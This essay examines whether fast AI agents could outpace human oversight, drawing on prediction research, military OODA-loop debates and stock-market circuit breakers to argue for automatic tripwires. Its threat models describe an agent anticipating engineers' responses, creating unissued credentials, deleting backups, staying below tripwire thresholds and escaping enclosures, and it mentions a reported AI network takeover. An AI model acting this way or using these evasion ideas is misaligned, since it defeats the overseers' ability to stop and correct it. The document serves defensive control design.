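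In the control model, only the product of growth rate and delay matters, so halving either has the same effect on whether a simple correction can work. In a queue, the most important number is how close the load is to 100%. An error of one request an hour hardly matters at six requests an hour, but at 11 it can be the difference between a one-hour delay and one that grows without limit.

Coverage is worth testing separately, because improving the other numbers can't make up for a route that stays open. A team can pause an agent during a drill and check whether its scheduled jobs, helper agents and access tokens have stopped working too.

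## Can an AI work out human responses in advance?

A team that can revoke all of an agent's credentials within five minutes may still fail if the agent has already created a new one. According to a stronger form of the argument from speed, a fast AI system can work out what people are likely to do, prepare a response to each possibility, and use the right one as soon as they act.

If an AI can work out human responses in advance, responding within the harm window would not be enough, because that test assumes the first intervention works. Suppose the harm window is 15 minutes, each attempt to stop the agent takes five, and the agent has prepared ways to defeat the first three. The fourth takes effect after 20 minutes, which is five minutes too late. The team would also experience the confusion Boyd described.

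The stronger argument matters for a system that works against its supervisors, either because it has acquired a goal of its own or because an attacker controls it. An ordinary malfunction does not involve working out human responses in advance.

### How the tree grows

Chess programs traditionally choose moves by looking ahead. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's answers to each, its own replies to those answers, and so on. It then picks the move that leads to the best position if both sides play well. An AI system could in principle plan the same way, treating its supervisors as the opponent.

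Suppose an agent is trying to keep its access to a company's servers, and the engineers can respond in five ways: check the disks, pause the agent, revoke its access, disconnect the servers or call a colleague. Preparing for one round takes five replies. Each reply leads to a new situation, in which the engineers may again have five choices, so preparing for two rounds takes 5 + 25 = 30 replies. With *r* possible responses and *n* rounds, the number of replies is

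*r* + *r*² + … + *rⁿ*

| Rounds | 3 responses each time | 5 responses | 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 420 |
| 3 | 39 | 155 | 8,420 |
| 6 | 1,092 | 19,530 | 67 million |

These figures assume that the agent already knows its best reply in each situation. If it has to compare ten candidate replies in each round, and there are five possible human responses to each, six rounds produce 50⁶, or about 16 billion, sequences.

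At ten seconds per call to a large model, preparing one round of five replies would take 50 seconds. Because each reply branches into five more, three rounds would take 26 minutes and six would take 54 hours. Copies of the agent could work on separate branches at the same time, and a thousand copies might finish all six rounds in under four minutes. Computing power therefore limits how far ahead the agent can look, but it hardly restricts looking one or two rounds ahead.

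The agent can also save work by preparing only for the three most likely responses in each round, which cuts the number of replies over six rounds from 19,530 to 1,092. But if those three include what the engineers actually do nine times out of ten, the chance that the agent has a reply ready in all six rounds is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Small prediction errors add up quickly, so the argument depends more on how accurately the system predicts people's responses than on how fast it computes.

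### Correct but late

Preparation and speed are easy to confuse because both make a reply arrive sooner. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment that separates them, using agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Such agents often work out the right action too late to take it.

In the main test, a prompt to press one of three keys appeared on the screen and vanished a fraction of a second later. The agent knew the three possible keys but not which one it would have to press. An ordinary agent looked at the screen and then generated its action, which took a median of 567 milliseconds. Before the prompt appeared, a prepared agent wrote a short list that paired a condition with an action for each key. When the screen changed, a brief call to the same model picked the matching entry in about 325 milliseconds, and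 the stored action ran without further reasoning.

With 650 milliseconds to respond, the prepared agent pressed the right key in time in 33 of 42 trials and the ordinary agent in 21. With 500 milliseconds, the prepared agent succeeded in 28 trials and the ordinary agent in none. Neither could respond in time at 250 milliseconds, and both nearly always succeeded with a second or more, so preparation made a difference only in a narrow range between those limits.

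Two other versions show that acting early isn't enough, since both scored zero at 600 and 650 milliseconds. One committed to a sequence of key presses without looking at the prompt. The other predicted two steps ahead but planned again after every observation, so it had to generate new text while the prompt was on the screen. This used up the time that the prediction should have saved.

Only one round of preparation was useful. In a later test at 600 milliseconds, a list with one entry for each of the three keys succeeded in all 42 trials, and letting agents plan a second round did not improve the results. In a version with five possible outcomes, agents whose lists had too few entries sometimes pressed the wrong key instead of just missing the deadline.

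The benefit also depended on the model. Dong, Qian and colleagues tried six models, and only two, which have similar architectures, gained from preparation. The others were too slow at matching the screen to the list, wrote invalid lists, or picked the wrong entry. Preparation made no overall difference on 39 tasks from an outside benchmark, where the prepared agent completed six and the ordinary agent seven. The four tasks that only the prepared agent completed had replies that it could list beforehand. The five that only the ordinary agent completed required several steps in order, or information that appeared late.

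The experiment supports the mechanism behind the simulation argument, but only for a single step with a few known outcomes. The prompt wasn't deceptive, and it always produced one of the listed outcomes. The AI was also the slower side, and it made up for this by preparing. People can prepare too, so an engineer with a rehearsed procedure may beat a much faster agent.

### Games and dogfights

Well-known contests between AI systems and people provide less evidence about prediction. In 2019, DeepMind published results for AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. In 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight trials for AI pilots. A machine can win such a contest by reacting sooner, controlling its forces more precisely, or anticipating its opponent, and the score alone does not show which. Separating these explanations would require a match in which the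 machine had the same reaction delay and view of the game as a human player.

Johnson (2022) also cautions, in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, that both systems worked in narrow, controlled settings with clear rules, whereas an enemy in war rarely follows the same rules and often tries to change them. An engineer can do the same by unplugging a network cable, an action that a model of the company's software may not include.

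More recently, AI pilots have flown a real aircraft, the X-62A, in manoeuvres against human pilots. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, an article for the US Army War College, White (2026) cites these flights as a demonstration that machine learning can position an aircraft by anticipating aggressive human manoeuvres. That may well be true, but an aircraft that reacted very quickly to the start of a manoeuvre would look much the same from outside, and White gives no measurement that would distinguish anticipation from fast reaction.

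### How well AI predicts chess players

Chess is a better place to test prediction, because researchers can compare a model's guess with the move a person made. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a model trained to predict human moves from the position and both players' ratings. On 884,049 positions from fast online games, its first guess was right 57.1% of the time. If its guesses were independent, Maia-3 would predict five moves in a row about 6% of the time.

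A system that prepares several replies only needs the person's actual move to be among those it predicted. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, built models of eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. In 95% of positions, the player's actual move was among the model's five most likely. If moves are again assumed to be independent, the chance of this happening ten times in a row is only about 60%. A complete tree with five predicted moves at each of those ten turns would have nearly ten million branches at the last step.

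The five-move list came from a general model of strong players that had seen none of the eight players' games. Compared with that model, training on each player's own games raised the probability given to the actual move by less than 1% on average. The personal models did learn something about individual players, since each player's own model predicted that player's moves better than the other seven models did.

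Hanna also tested whether models of two people can reproduce what happens when those people meet, which is close to what the simulation argument requires. The models learned from each player's games against outsiders and then played one another, and Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight players. With the better method, an average of 44% of the simulated games would have needed a different opening to match the real mix of openings. For general models, the figure was 55%. Much of the 44% difference is due to chance, because some pairs had played as few as 25 real games. Hanna estimates that samples this small would produce a difference of about 32% even if the simulation were perfect.

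The same method did not improve the predicted share of wins, draws and losses. Another method slightly improved those predictions but barely improved the predicted openings. Simulating a meeting between two particular people is therefore partly possible, at least for experts in a game with fixed rules and thousands of recorded moves. An AI system that tried to simulate an operations team would usually have much less data to learn from.

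### How well AI predicts people in general

Outside games, the largest tests use "digital twins", language models that receive information about a real person and answer questions in that person's place. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked both new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

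On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the twins scored 0.748. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's averaged about 0.20, a measure of how well the twins' answers reflected differences between people. Replacing the original model, GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results.

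Some earlier results look much better. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a study that built agents from two-hour interviews and surveys of 1,052 people. The agents matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. However, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) points out that a model can do well on this type of score by giving everybody the average answer.

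Ahn and colleagues therefore separated the average answer to each question from each person's difference from that average. In four datasets, the models' predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in those differences. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored better than the models in all four. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires, where most models stayed close to the population average even when they had samples of the person's writing. Today's best models are newer than those tested and may do better.

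The models are much better at predicting groups. Across 133 questions, the average prediction correlated with the average human answer at 0.77. Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer from their twins was about as accurate as the average from a survey of ten people.

An AI system may not need to predict how a particular engineer will respond. It could expect most engineers to suspect a hardware fault first, ask a manager before doing anything drastic, and revoke credentials in the usual order. If only a few responses are plausible and a written procedure lists them, the company gets little protection from the system's poor predictions about individuals.

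The twins also tended to answer factual questions correctly when their human counterparts did not, and they chose the more rational option more often. An AI system with the same bias would predict that its supervisors will understand the problem sooner than they do. It might then prepare for a quick, sensible response when the actual response is slow and confused. That would probably help the system when the delay gives it more time, but it could disrupt a plan that depends on people acting sensibly.

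### What more thinking cannot supply

The chess results suggest that faster hardware alone would not fix failed predictions, because too little time to think is not the only cause. Allie, an earlier move-predicting system, was right 55.7% of the time without searching ahead and 55.9% with it, according to Monroe and colleagues. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the first Maia, found that the usual search method tended to make predictions of human moves worse. People often play weaker moves than the ones a search finds.

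An AI may lack some of the information it needs. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) paired a fast model with a slow reasoning model in the video game Doom. The models received a written description that showed when a door was closed, but not whether it was locked. After Bailo told the reasoning model that some doors need keys, it mistook ordinary doors for locked ones. Without that hint, it went back to collecting items. The player did not reach the exit in any of 33 games. The game also kept running while the reasoning model worked, so 12 seconds of reasoning used up 12 seconds of play.

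When two situations look identical to an AI but need different replies, it cannot tell them apart by reasoning. If one of them occurs 60% of the time, the AI's best choice will be right 60% of the time, however long it thinks. An AI that cannot tell whether the on-call engineer is awake has this problem. It could find out by setting off a minor alarm and timing the response, but this would alert the company to trouble and might start the response early.

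Chance also limits how well an AI can predict people's answers. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Between the two occasions, 38.8% of the variation in how they differed from the average did not persist, so no predictor could have matched it. Much of the rest came from how a particular person answers a particular question. The language model recovered about a tenth of that part, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

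A person's past behaviour in the same situation is therefore far more informative than a long description of the person. For a company, the closest equivalents are its incident reports, chat logs and drill records. An agent that can read them may predict the next response much better than the survey results suggest. Restricting access to these records has little downside, but it will not hide responses that are standard across the industry.

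People can also make themselves harder to predict. If two responses work equally well and the team tosses a coin to choose between them, no simulation can predict the choice correctly more than half the time. This helps little if one response is clearly worse or if the agent can prepare for both.

Unpredictability also doesn't help when a single action defeats every response. In the invented case, an agent that deleted the backup first would not need to know whether the engineer would check the disks, call a manager or revoke its access, because none of these would bring the records back. The simulation argument is most convincing here, but only because the agent hardly has to simulate anything. The danger comes from the agent's access to the backup, which the company can remove without having to predict better than the agent does.

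### The dispute over "Predict-Act"

Military writers disagree about how far prediction can replace the rest of Boyd's cycle. White, the deputy director of a strategy centre at the US Army War College, argued in August 2026 that the armed forces are already turning the loop into a straight line. First, software merges observation and orientation into instant recognition, as when an F-35 fighter combines its sensor data into one picture on the pilot's visor. Then software forecasts the enemy's next moves, while a person still decides. Finally, the system predicts what will happen, attaches a confidence score, and, if the score passes a set threshold, acts without human approval.

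White calls this last arrangement "Predict-Act". Its aim is to forecast the enemy's move and act first, closing off the enemy's options. Humans contribute earlier, when a commander sets the conditions under which the machine will act.

White's examples of systems that already work this way include the naval defence systems Aegis and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which track incoming weapons and fire interceptors automatically. But these systems mostly predict the path of an object in flight, which over a few seconds depends largely on physics. Their success is weak evidence that an AI can predict an enemy commander's next decision, which depends on what the commander knows, fears and wants.

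White does not think the change is safe. The system acts on a prediction "without necessarily understanding why" it should be true, and it may miss something new because it learned from past events. An enemy can also feed it false signals to provoke a predictable reaction. White recommends requiring near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis, accepting lower confidence when defending against fast attacks, and making restraint the default when there is uncertainty.

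A system with a 95% confidence threshold may still be wrong up to once in every 20 times it acts, even if its confidence scores are accurate on average. An enemy who learns which false signals produce high scores can make it wrong far more often.

Owen Daniels and James Johnson objected to the emphasis on speed some years earlier. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021), Daniels warns that talk of outpacing an adversary's loop can lead planners to assume that the adversary thinks as they do and has the same information. Someone who goes through the loop so quickly that they lose track of what the adversary is doing may also do worse than someone who waits for the right moment. Daniels cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which machine speed made a crisis escalate faster, and the machines were worse than people at responding to signals meant to calm it.

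The survey results support the warning against assuming that others think as you do. For example, the digital twins were biased towards rational answers because the model partly substituted its own knowledge for that of the person it was meant to imitate.

Johnson's objection concerns orientation, the part of Boyd's cycle that involves interpreting observations. Johnson argues that machine predictions get worse when data are scarce or unreliable, and that nuclear war is the extreme case. Because there are hardly any real examples to learn from, a system would have to train on simulations, and its forecasts of an enemy's behaviour would only be as good as the assumptions in those simulations.

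Johnson also argues that machines cannot adapt to novel situations as people can. That claim now looks wrong, since the Astra models' takeover of the Zero Energy network shows that an AI system can orient itself in an unfamiliar computer network. But the models could probe that network as often as they liked, which an AI system cannot do with an enemy government's intentions. Johnson's point about scarce data still holds, and it applies to an operations team that has never dealt with a hostile agent, because nobody has a record of how such a team responds.

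White and the two critics all think that speed without understanding is dangerous. They differ mainly over what to do about it. White accepts that some decisions will be too fast for people and wants commanders to set limits beforehand, whereas Johnson expects people to become more important during the fight. For the fastest events, White is probably right, because even a person who understands the situation perfectly cannot act within a second or two.

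### Responses that cannot be outrun

A company can commit to a response before anything happens. For example, it might set its servers to cut off any agent that uses a credential nobody issued to it. The decision latency is then close to zero, so even a very fast agent has almost no time to act between the sign of trouble and the decision.

Commitment also makes the company's behaviour completely predictable. The agent now needs only a copy of the rule instead of a model of the engineers, and its tree shrinks to one human response per round. If the rule covers only some credentials, the agent can use the others. An attacker might also break the rule on purpose to make the company shut down a useful system at a bad moment, just as White's enemy uses false signals.

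Anticipating a response helps the agent only if there is a way around it. A chess player can see a forced checkmate several moves ahead and still be unable to prevent it. Likewise, if every route to the backup passes through the same check, an agent that has read the rule and simulated a million attempts will find that they all end with its access cut off.

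## Setting automatic tripwires before the event

A *tripwire* is a condition set in advance that triggers a fixed response, such as a rule that cuts off any agent using an unissued credential. People can take weeks to choose the condition and the response, and can test the rule on old logs. During the event, software only has to check the condition and act. This is the most direct answer to the argument that people will be too slow, because they do the slow thinking beforehand, when it doesn't add to the response time.

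Japan uses automatic tripwires to protect its trains. Detectors pick up an earthquake and begin stopping trains before the shaking reaches them. Sandberg points out that this became possible once detection, transmission and reaction were fast enough. The most damaging waves travel through rock at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, while a warning signal takes almost no time. If an earthquake starts 100 kilometres from the line, trains get a little under half a minute of warning. A fast train cannot stop in that time, but it can lose much of its speed. A controller who paused to consider whether the warning was genuine would use up most of that time.

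A stop button, unlike a tripwire, works only if someone presses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law provides for halting dangerous machines, describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts station. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Pressing the button required no permission or expertise, so the delay came entirely from waiting for somebody to act.

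The invented company could have configured its servers to suspend any agent that deleted more than 100 live customer records within a minute. If the agent deleted records that fast, it would have lost access by 2:01, eight minutes before it reached the backup. The engineer could then have taken until morning to find out what went wrong.

### Bostrom's tripwires

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed tripwires as one of several ways to limit what an AI system can do. He describes them as mechanisms that detect when a system escapes its confinement or tries something forbidden, and that respond without waiting for a person. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, says the developer would test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crossed some boundary. The test could cover the system's behaviour, its abilities or the content of its processing.

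Developers could combine this with a honeypot, which is bait for a misbehaving system, such as a file of fake passwords. Honeypots make good triggers because no ordinary task involves touching them, so false trips should be rare.

A tripwire that triggers at a set level of ability may trigger too late. Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that once a system has dangerously high general ability, it may already be able to prevent its own shutdown. The threshold therefore has to be well below that level, which means stopping some systems that are still harmless.

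### What the designers have to decide

The hardest choice is what to measure. Sandberg's test is that the trigger should be both necessary and sufficient for a stop. The condition should hold whenever a stop is justified, so that no emergency goes unnoticed, and only then, so that there are no false trips. Sandberg adds that the measurement must be high-quality, since a poor one may track the wrong thing altogether.

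The company's 100-record rule fails both parts of the test. An agent may have good reason to delete 300 accounts that customers have just closed, but doing so would trigger the rule. An agent could also destroy the only backup with one command without triggering the rule, because no live records would be deleted. A separate rule that suspends any agent trying to delete a backup comes much closer to passing, because an agent that clears old files has no legitimate reason to delete backups.

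The threshold determines the balance between false trips and missed emergencies. A fixed threshold can also become outdated. If the company's customer base grows tenfold, routine tidying may exceed 100 records a minute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves thresholds to deployers, the organisations that put an agent to work. This is sensible, because an action that is routine in one company may be disastrous in another. But it also lets the people whose work a tripwire interrupts weaken it.

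The Singapore guidance recommends a range of responses, from slowing an agent down, through pausing and isolating it, to shutting it down completely. Whichever response the designers choose has to leave things in a safe state. Perez notes that escalators are generally safe to stop at once, but stopping a process plant abruptly can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in stages. Similarly, an agent that loses access halfway through moving records between two databases may leave the records in neither.

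Someone also has to decide who may restart the system, and on what evidence. If the agent can restart itself, the tripwire only delays it. If an engineer can restart it with one click, approval fatigue sets in, as it does with permission requests. A restart in June 2026 followed a better pattern, although it came after a government order rather than a tripwire. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block the bypass, and restored access in stages until 1 July. Few laws require such a process. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, policies and company frameworks and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified when operation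 may resume.

Finally, a tripwire needs regular testing, because it may go unused for years and could fail unnoticed in that time. OpenAI discovered such a fault during the incident of 20 September 2026, when a training run that should have stopped automatically continued for two and a half hours. A useful test simulates the trigger and then confirms that the agent has stopped.

### Stock market circuit breakers

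Stock exchanges have the longest public record of setting and changing tripwires. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell 22.6%. The exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that pause all trading after a severe fall. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at the request of their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the history.

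| Rules from | Index | First trigger | Later triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow Jones | 250 points (12% at the time) | 400 points (19%) |
| January 1997 | Dow Jones | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) |
| April 1998 | Dow Jones | 10% | 20% and 30% |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7% | 13% and 20% |

The early rules show how a fixed threshold can become too sensitive over time. Share prices rose so much after 1988 that the same number of points became a much smaller percentage of the Dow, and raising the thresholds in January 1997 did not make up the difference. The breakers tripped for the first time on 27 October 1997, when 350 points was a fall of only 4.54%. After a 30-minute halt, the Dow fell another 200 points, and the second trigger closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The exchanges then switched to percentage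 thresholds and set them much higher.

### The Flash Crash

The higher thresholds failed in the opposite way. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes, then rebounded within minutes. The market-wide breaker never tripped, because the fall did not reach 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have tripped it, because that trigger applied only until 2:30 and the crash began at 2:32.

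A much smaller tripwire did work. CME, which runs the market in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, has a rule that briefly pauses trading when prices move too violently. According to CME Group, the contract fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5. The rule stopped trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. After trading restarted, the price rose more than 40 points, or about 4%.

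FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased after the pause and buyers returned. A fund manager's selling program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, kept running until 2:51 as the market rose. The timing suggests that the pause helped without removing the cause or requiring anyone to know what it was, though one event cannot prove that prices would not have recovered anyway. The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for most people to work out what is happening but was evidently long enough for new orders to arrive.

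The pause covered only futures. Among individual securities, 14% fell further than the broad market, some to one cent. In testimony later that month, the SEC's chair told Congress of a "sudden evaporation of meaningful prices" for many major stocks. In June the SEC approved a circuit breaker for single stocks. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), it halted a stock on every American market for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The SEC also banned stub quotes, which are placeholder orders at prices nobody expects to trade at. From 2012 the market-wide breaker used lower thresholds, shorter halts and the broader S&P 500 index, and its first two levels applied until 3:25 p.m.

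A scheme called limit up/limit down later replaced the single-stock breaker. It sets a band around each security's average price over the last five minutes. For a large company's stock with an average of $25, the band is 5% either way, from $23.75 to $26.25. If the best selling price drops to the bottom of the band, or the best buying price rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel the orders at that price. If they don't, trading pauses for five minutes.

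The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions when a price reached the edge of its band and 10,763 pauses, an average of about 43 per trading day, or roughly one per security over the year. Nearly nine times out of ten, the brief first stage ended without a pause. An agent's tripwire could work the same way, holding an action for a few seconds and suspending the agent only if the condition persists.

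### August 2015

American markets opened sharply lower on Monday, 24 August 2015, and the new rules stopped both too much trading and too little that morning. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the main findings of the SEC's research note, reports that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was down 7.8% by 9:35. The index should therefore have passed the 7% trigger for the market-wide breaker, but the published index fell only 5.2% and the breaker did not trip.

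The index was out of date. Its publisher used prices from each stock's main exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the index companies it lists. For the rest, the calculation still used Friday's closing prices. The threshold was the same one that worked in 2020, but the measurement did not meet Sandberg's quality requirement.

Meanwhile the single-stock rule tripped 1,278 times. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of other securities. Traders value such a fund by the prices of its holdings, but safeguards at the New York exchange had delayed the opening of nearly half of those holdings. Fund prices then plunged and tripped their own halts. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*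 reports that some funds traded far below the value of their assets.

The delays do not explain everything. A fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq stocks opened on time. In addition, 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt. Still, the morning shows how a safeguard in one place can remove information that people elsewhere need, and so trigger another safeguard.

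### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index, up or down, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day (BOFIT, 2016). The breaker closed the market on Monday 4 January and again that Thursday. Thursday's session lasted only 29 minutes (Cendrowski, 2016). The first halt must have taken up 15 of those minutes, so people could trade for about 14.

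The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect". Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes analysts who thought the triggers were too low and too close together. A trader who expects the market to close after a 7% fall has a reason to sell when it has fallen 5%, which is called the magnet effect. Some economists who later studied the trading data found no such effect, so the magnet effect may not have caused the second closure. But American exchanges had suspected after 1997 that two low, closely spaced triggers encouraged selling, particularly when the second closed the market for the day.

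The American rules had a harder test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and each time the circuit breaker halted more than 9,000 securities for 15 minutes. On 16 March it tripped one second after the market opened.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18% |
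| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became less erratic soon after each restart. The index fell further on all four days but never reached the next trigger at 13%, which the group took as evidence against a magnet effect. However, its members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, which had helped to build the system, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without halts. There is much stronger evidence that the mechanism operated correctly than that it calmed the market.

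Those days also allow a rare direct comparison between an automatic stop and a manual one. CME did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff stopped the related futures by hand. They were already on a conference call with the other exchanges, waiting for the announcement, and had no decision to make. Stopping trading still took them about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

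The exchanges test the breaker four times a year. While preparing a 2019 test of reopening after a 20% fall, which has never happened under these rules, they found that their plans for reopening differed. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the same month as the four halts.

### When nearly every trip is false

An AI agent's tripwire may need to be far more selective than a stock market's. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and the tripwire fires wrongly once in every 100,000 actions. That 0.001% error rate produces ten false stops a day, or 3,650 a year. If there is one real emergency a year and the tripwire catches it 90% of the time, the company will average 0.9 real stops a year, so only about one stop in 4,000 will be real.

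The tripwire may still be worth having. If each false stop costs $20 in staff time and lost work, the false stops cost $73,000 a year. Preventing 0.9 emergencies a year is worth that if each emergency would cost more than about $81,000.

The people who investigate the stops, however, have good reason to loosen the threshold, because someone who handles ten a day may find at most one real emergency in a year. Suppose that loosening it reduces false stops from ten a day to one, but lowers the chance of catching an emergency from 90% to 60%. Staff will notice the drop in false stops the next day. They will also miss about one more emergency every three years, and by then few people will connect it with the change. The tripwire will even look more accurate, because about one stop in 600 will be real instead of one in 4,000.

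With the same costs, loosening the threshold saves about $66,000 a year, but it is a mistake if an emergency would cost more than $219,000. Few operators make this calculation. Conitzer expects a similar temptation with advanced AI. If a system shuts itself down as designed, its operators may turn it back on with a slightly higher shutdown threshold, and repeat this until the threshold no longer protects them.

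Requiring two triggers to fire before a stop can reduce false trips without missing so many emergencies. If each trigger fires wrongly once in 100,000 actions and their errors are unrelated, both will fire wrongly on the same action once in ten billion, or about once in 27 years at a million actions a day. If each independently catches 90% of emergencies, both will fire in 81% of them. In practice the errors will overlap, since an unusual but legitimate job may well trip both, so the improvement will be smaller. Making each stop less disruptive also helps, because people have much less reason to disable a tripwire that causes only a five-second hold that usually clears by itself.

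### Three objections

A tripwire only responds to what its designers thought of. Sandberg warns that market circuit breakers stop events described in advance but may let anything else through, "creating a false sense of security". Conitzer likewise says that AI developers may not know what to look for, especially if the system acts to avoid detection.

Designers can partly address this by measuring effects instead of causes. CME's rule paused the futures market without a description of the selling program because it measured price movements. A company can likewise protect its backup from every kind of deletion without listing the reasons an agent might delete it. It can also allow only approved actions and block everything else, which handles surprises much better but produces many more false trips. Neither method helps with a kind of harm nobody has thought to measure.

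A system that knows the trigger may also stay just below it. An agent aware of the 100-record rule could delete 99 records a minute. But at that rate, wiping a million records would take a week, which gives people plenty of time to notice, and a second limit on the daily total would catch the agent sooner. Limits on speed are therefore useful even against an agent that obeys them only to avoid the tripwire, but they don't protect against a single permitted action that does all the damage.

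Conitzer proposes a more radical tripwire, which the system itself would try to trigger. Its main goal would be to shut itself down, and it would do useful work only if it couldn't. The developer would put it inside two enclosures, with the off switch just outside the inner one. The inner enclosure would be just weak enough that a system with any dangerous ability could escape and switch itself off. Conitzer lists many ways this could fail. For example, the system might manipulate people from inside the enclosure or prepare the world for its shutdown in some harmful way, or training might not produce the intended goal. The idea is meant for future systems, and companies could not install it now.

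The remaining objection is that automatic responses can set each other off, as they probably did in August 2015. Companies whose agents depend on one another could have the same trouble. If one company suspends an agent that supplies prices, the missing data may trip another company's tripwire, and so on. The exchanges addressed this by coordinating on one index, one set of thresholds and one restart time. AI deployers have no equivalent. A chain of halts ends, at worst, when everything has stopped, but if the automatic responses are attacks, each one can trigger another from the other side's system.

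### When delay is the safeguard

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov correctly judged the alarm false and, according to Keating, took the risk of not alerting his superiors.

A tripwire connected to that system would have fired, meeting every rule about speed, and might have started a nuclear war. Petrov's hesitation was useful because he could consider whether the warning made sense, and the system could not. A false-trip rate that is only annoying when the response is to pause an agent is intolerable when the response is to launch missiles. If only one alarm in 4,000 is real, the company in the example loses some staff time, but a country with an automatic launch system would probably destroy an innocent country on the first day.

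The case for acting automatically depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Halting usually leaves things much as they were, and people can restart once they understand the situation. Escalation changes the situation for everyone else and often cannot be undone. White wants commanders to set automated circuit breakers before a fight begins, but also warns that opposing algorithms could start runaway crises. These positions are compatible if the breakers stop weapons rather than fire them. In 2024, the United States and China took the same view of nuclear weapons, declaring jointly that AI should not have authority to launch them.

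Designers have to compare the harm of responding to a false alarm with the harm of responding too late, whether the response halts a system or takes some other action. Cutting off an agent that manages a hospital's oxygen supply is a halt, but it could kill people. Defences against incoming missiles fire automatically because waiting would be fatal and their targets are usually unmistakable.

### What AI developers had adopted by late 2026

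AI developers often use "tripwire" to mean something slower. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a proposal about tripwire capabilities for if-then commitments, which are developers' promises to have certain protections in place or hold a model back if it can do some dangerous thing. The proposal suggests testing for these capabilities with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that developers could run in principle. One example is having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

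Like a tripwire, thresholds of this sort commit people in advance, but they don't trigger an automatic response. People still run the tests, interpret the results and decide what to do. That may be fast enough for deciding whether to release a model, which takes weeks, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is already deleting records. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's internal standard and found that none of the developers' frameworks "provides for halting a model already running".

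A company can have safeguards that its framework leaves out. OpenAI's training runs evidently had an automatic stop, since it failed in September. But outsiders cannot count on a mechanism that no published commitment mentions. Practice in general also seems poor. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible in principle, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. The database probably exaggerates the problem, because systems stopped before they did any harm are unlikely to appear in it.

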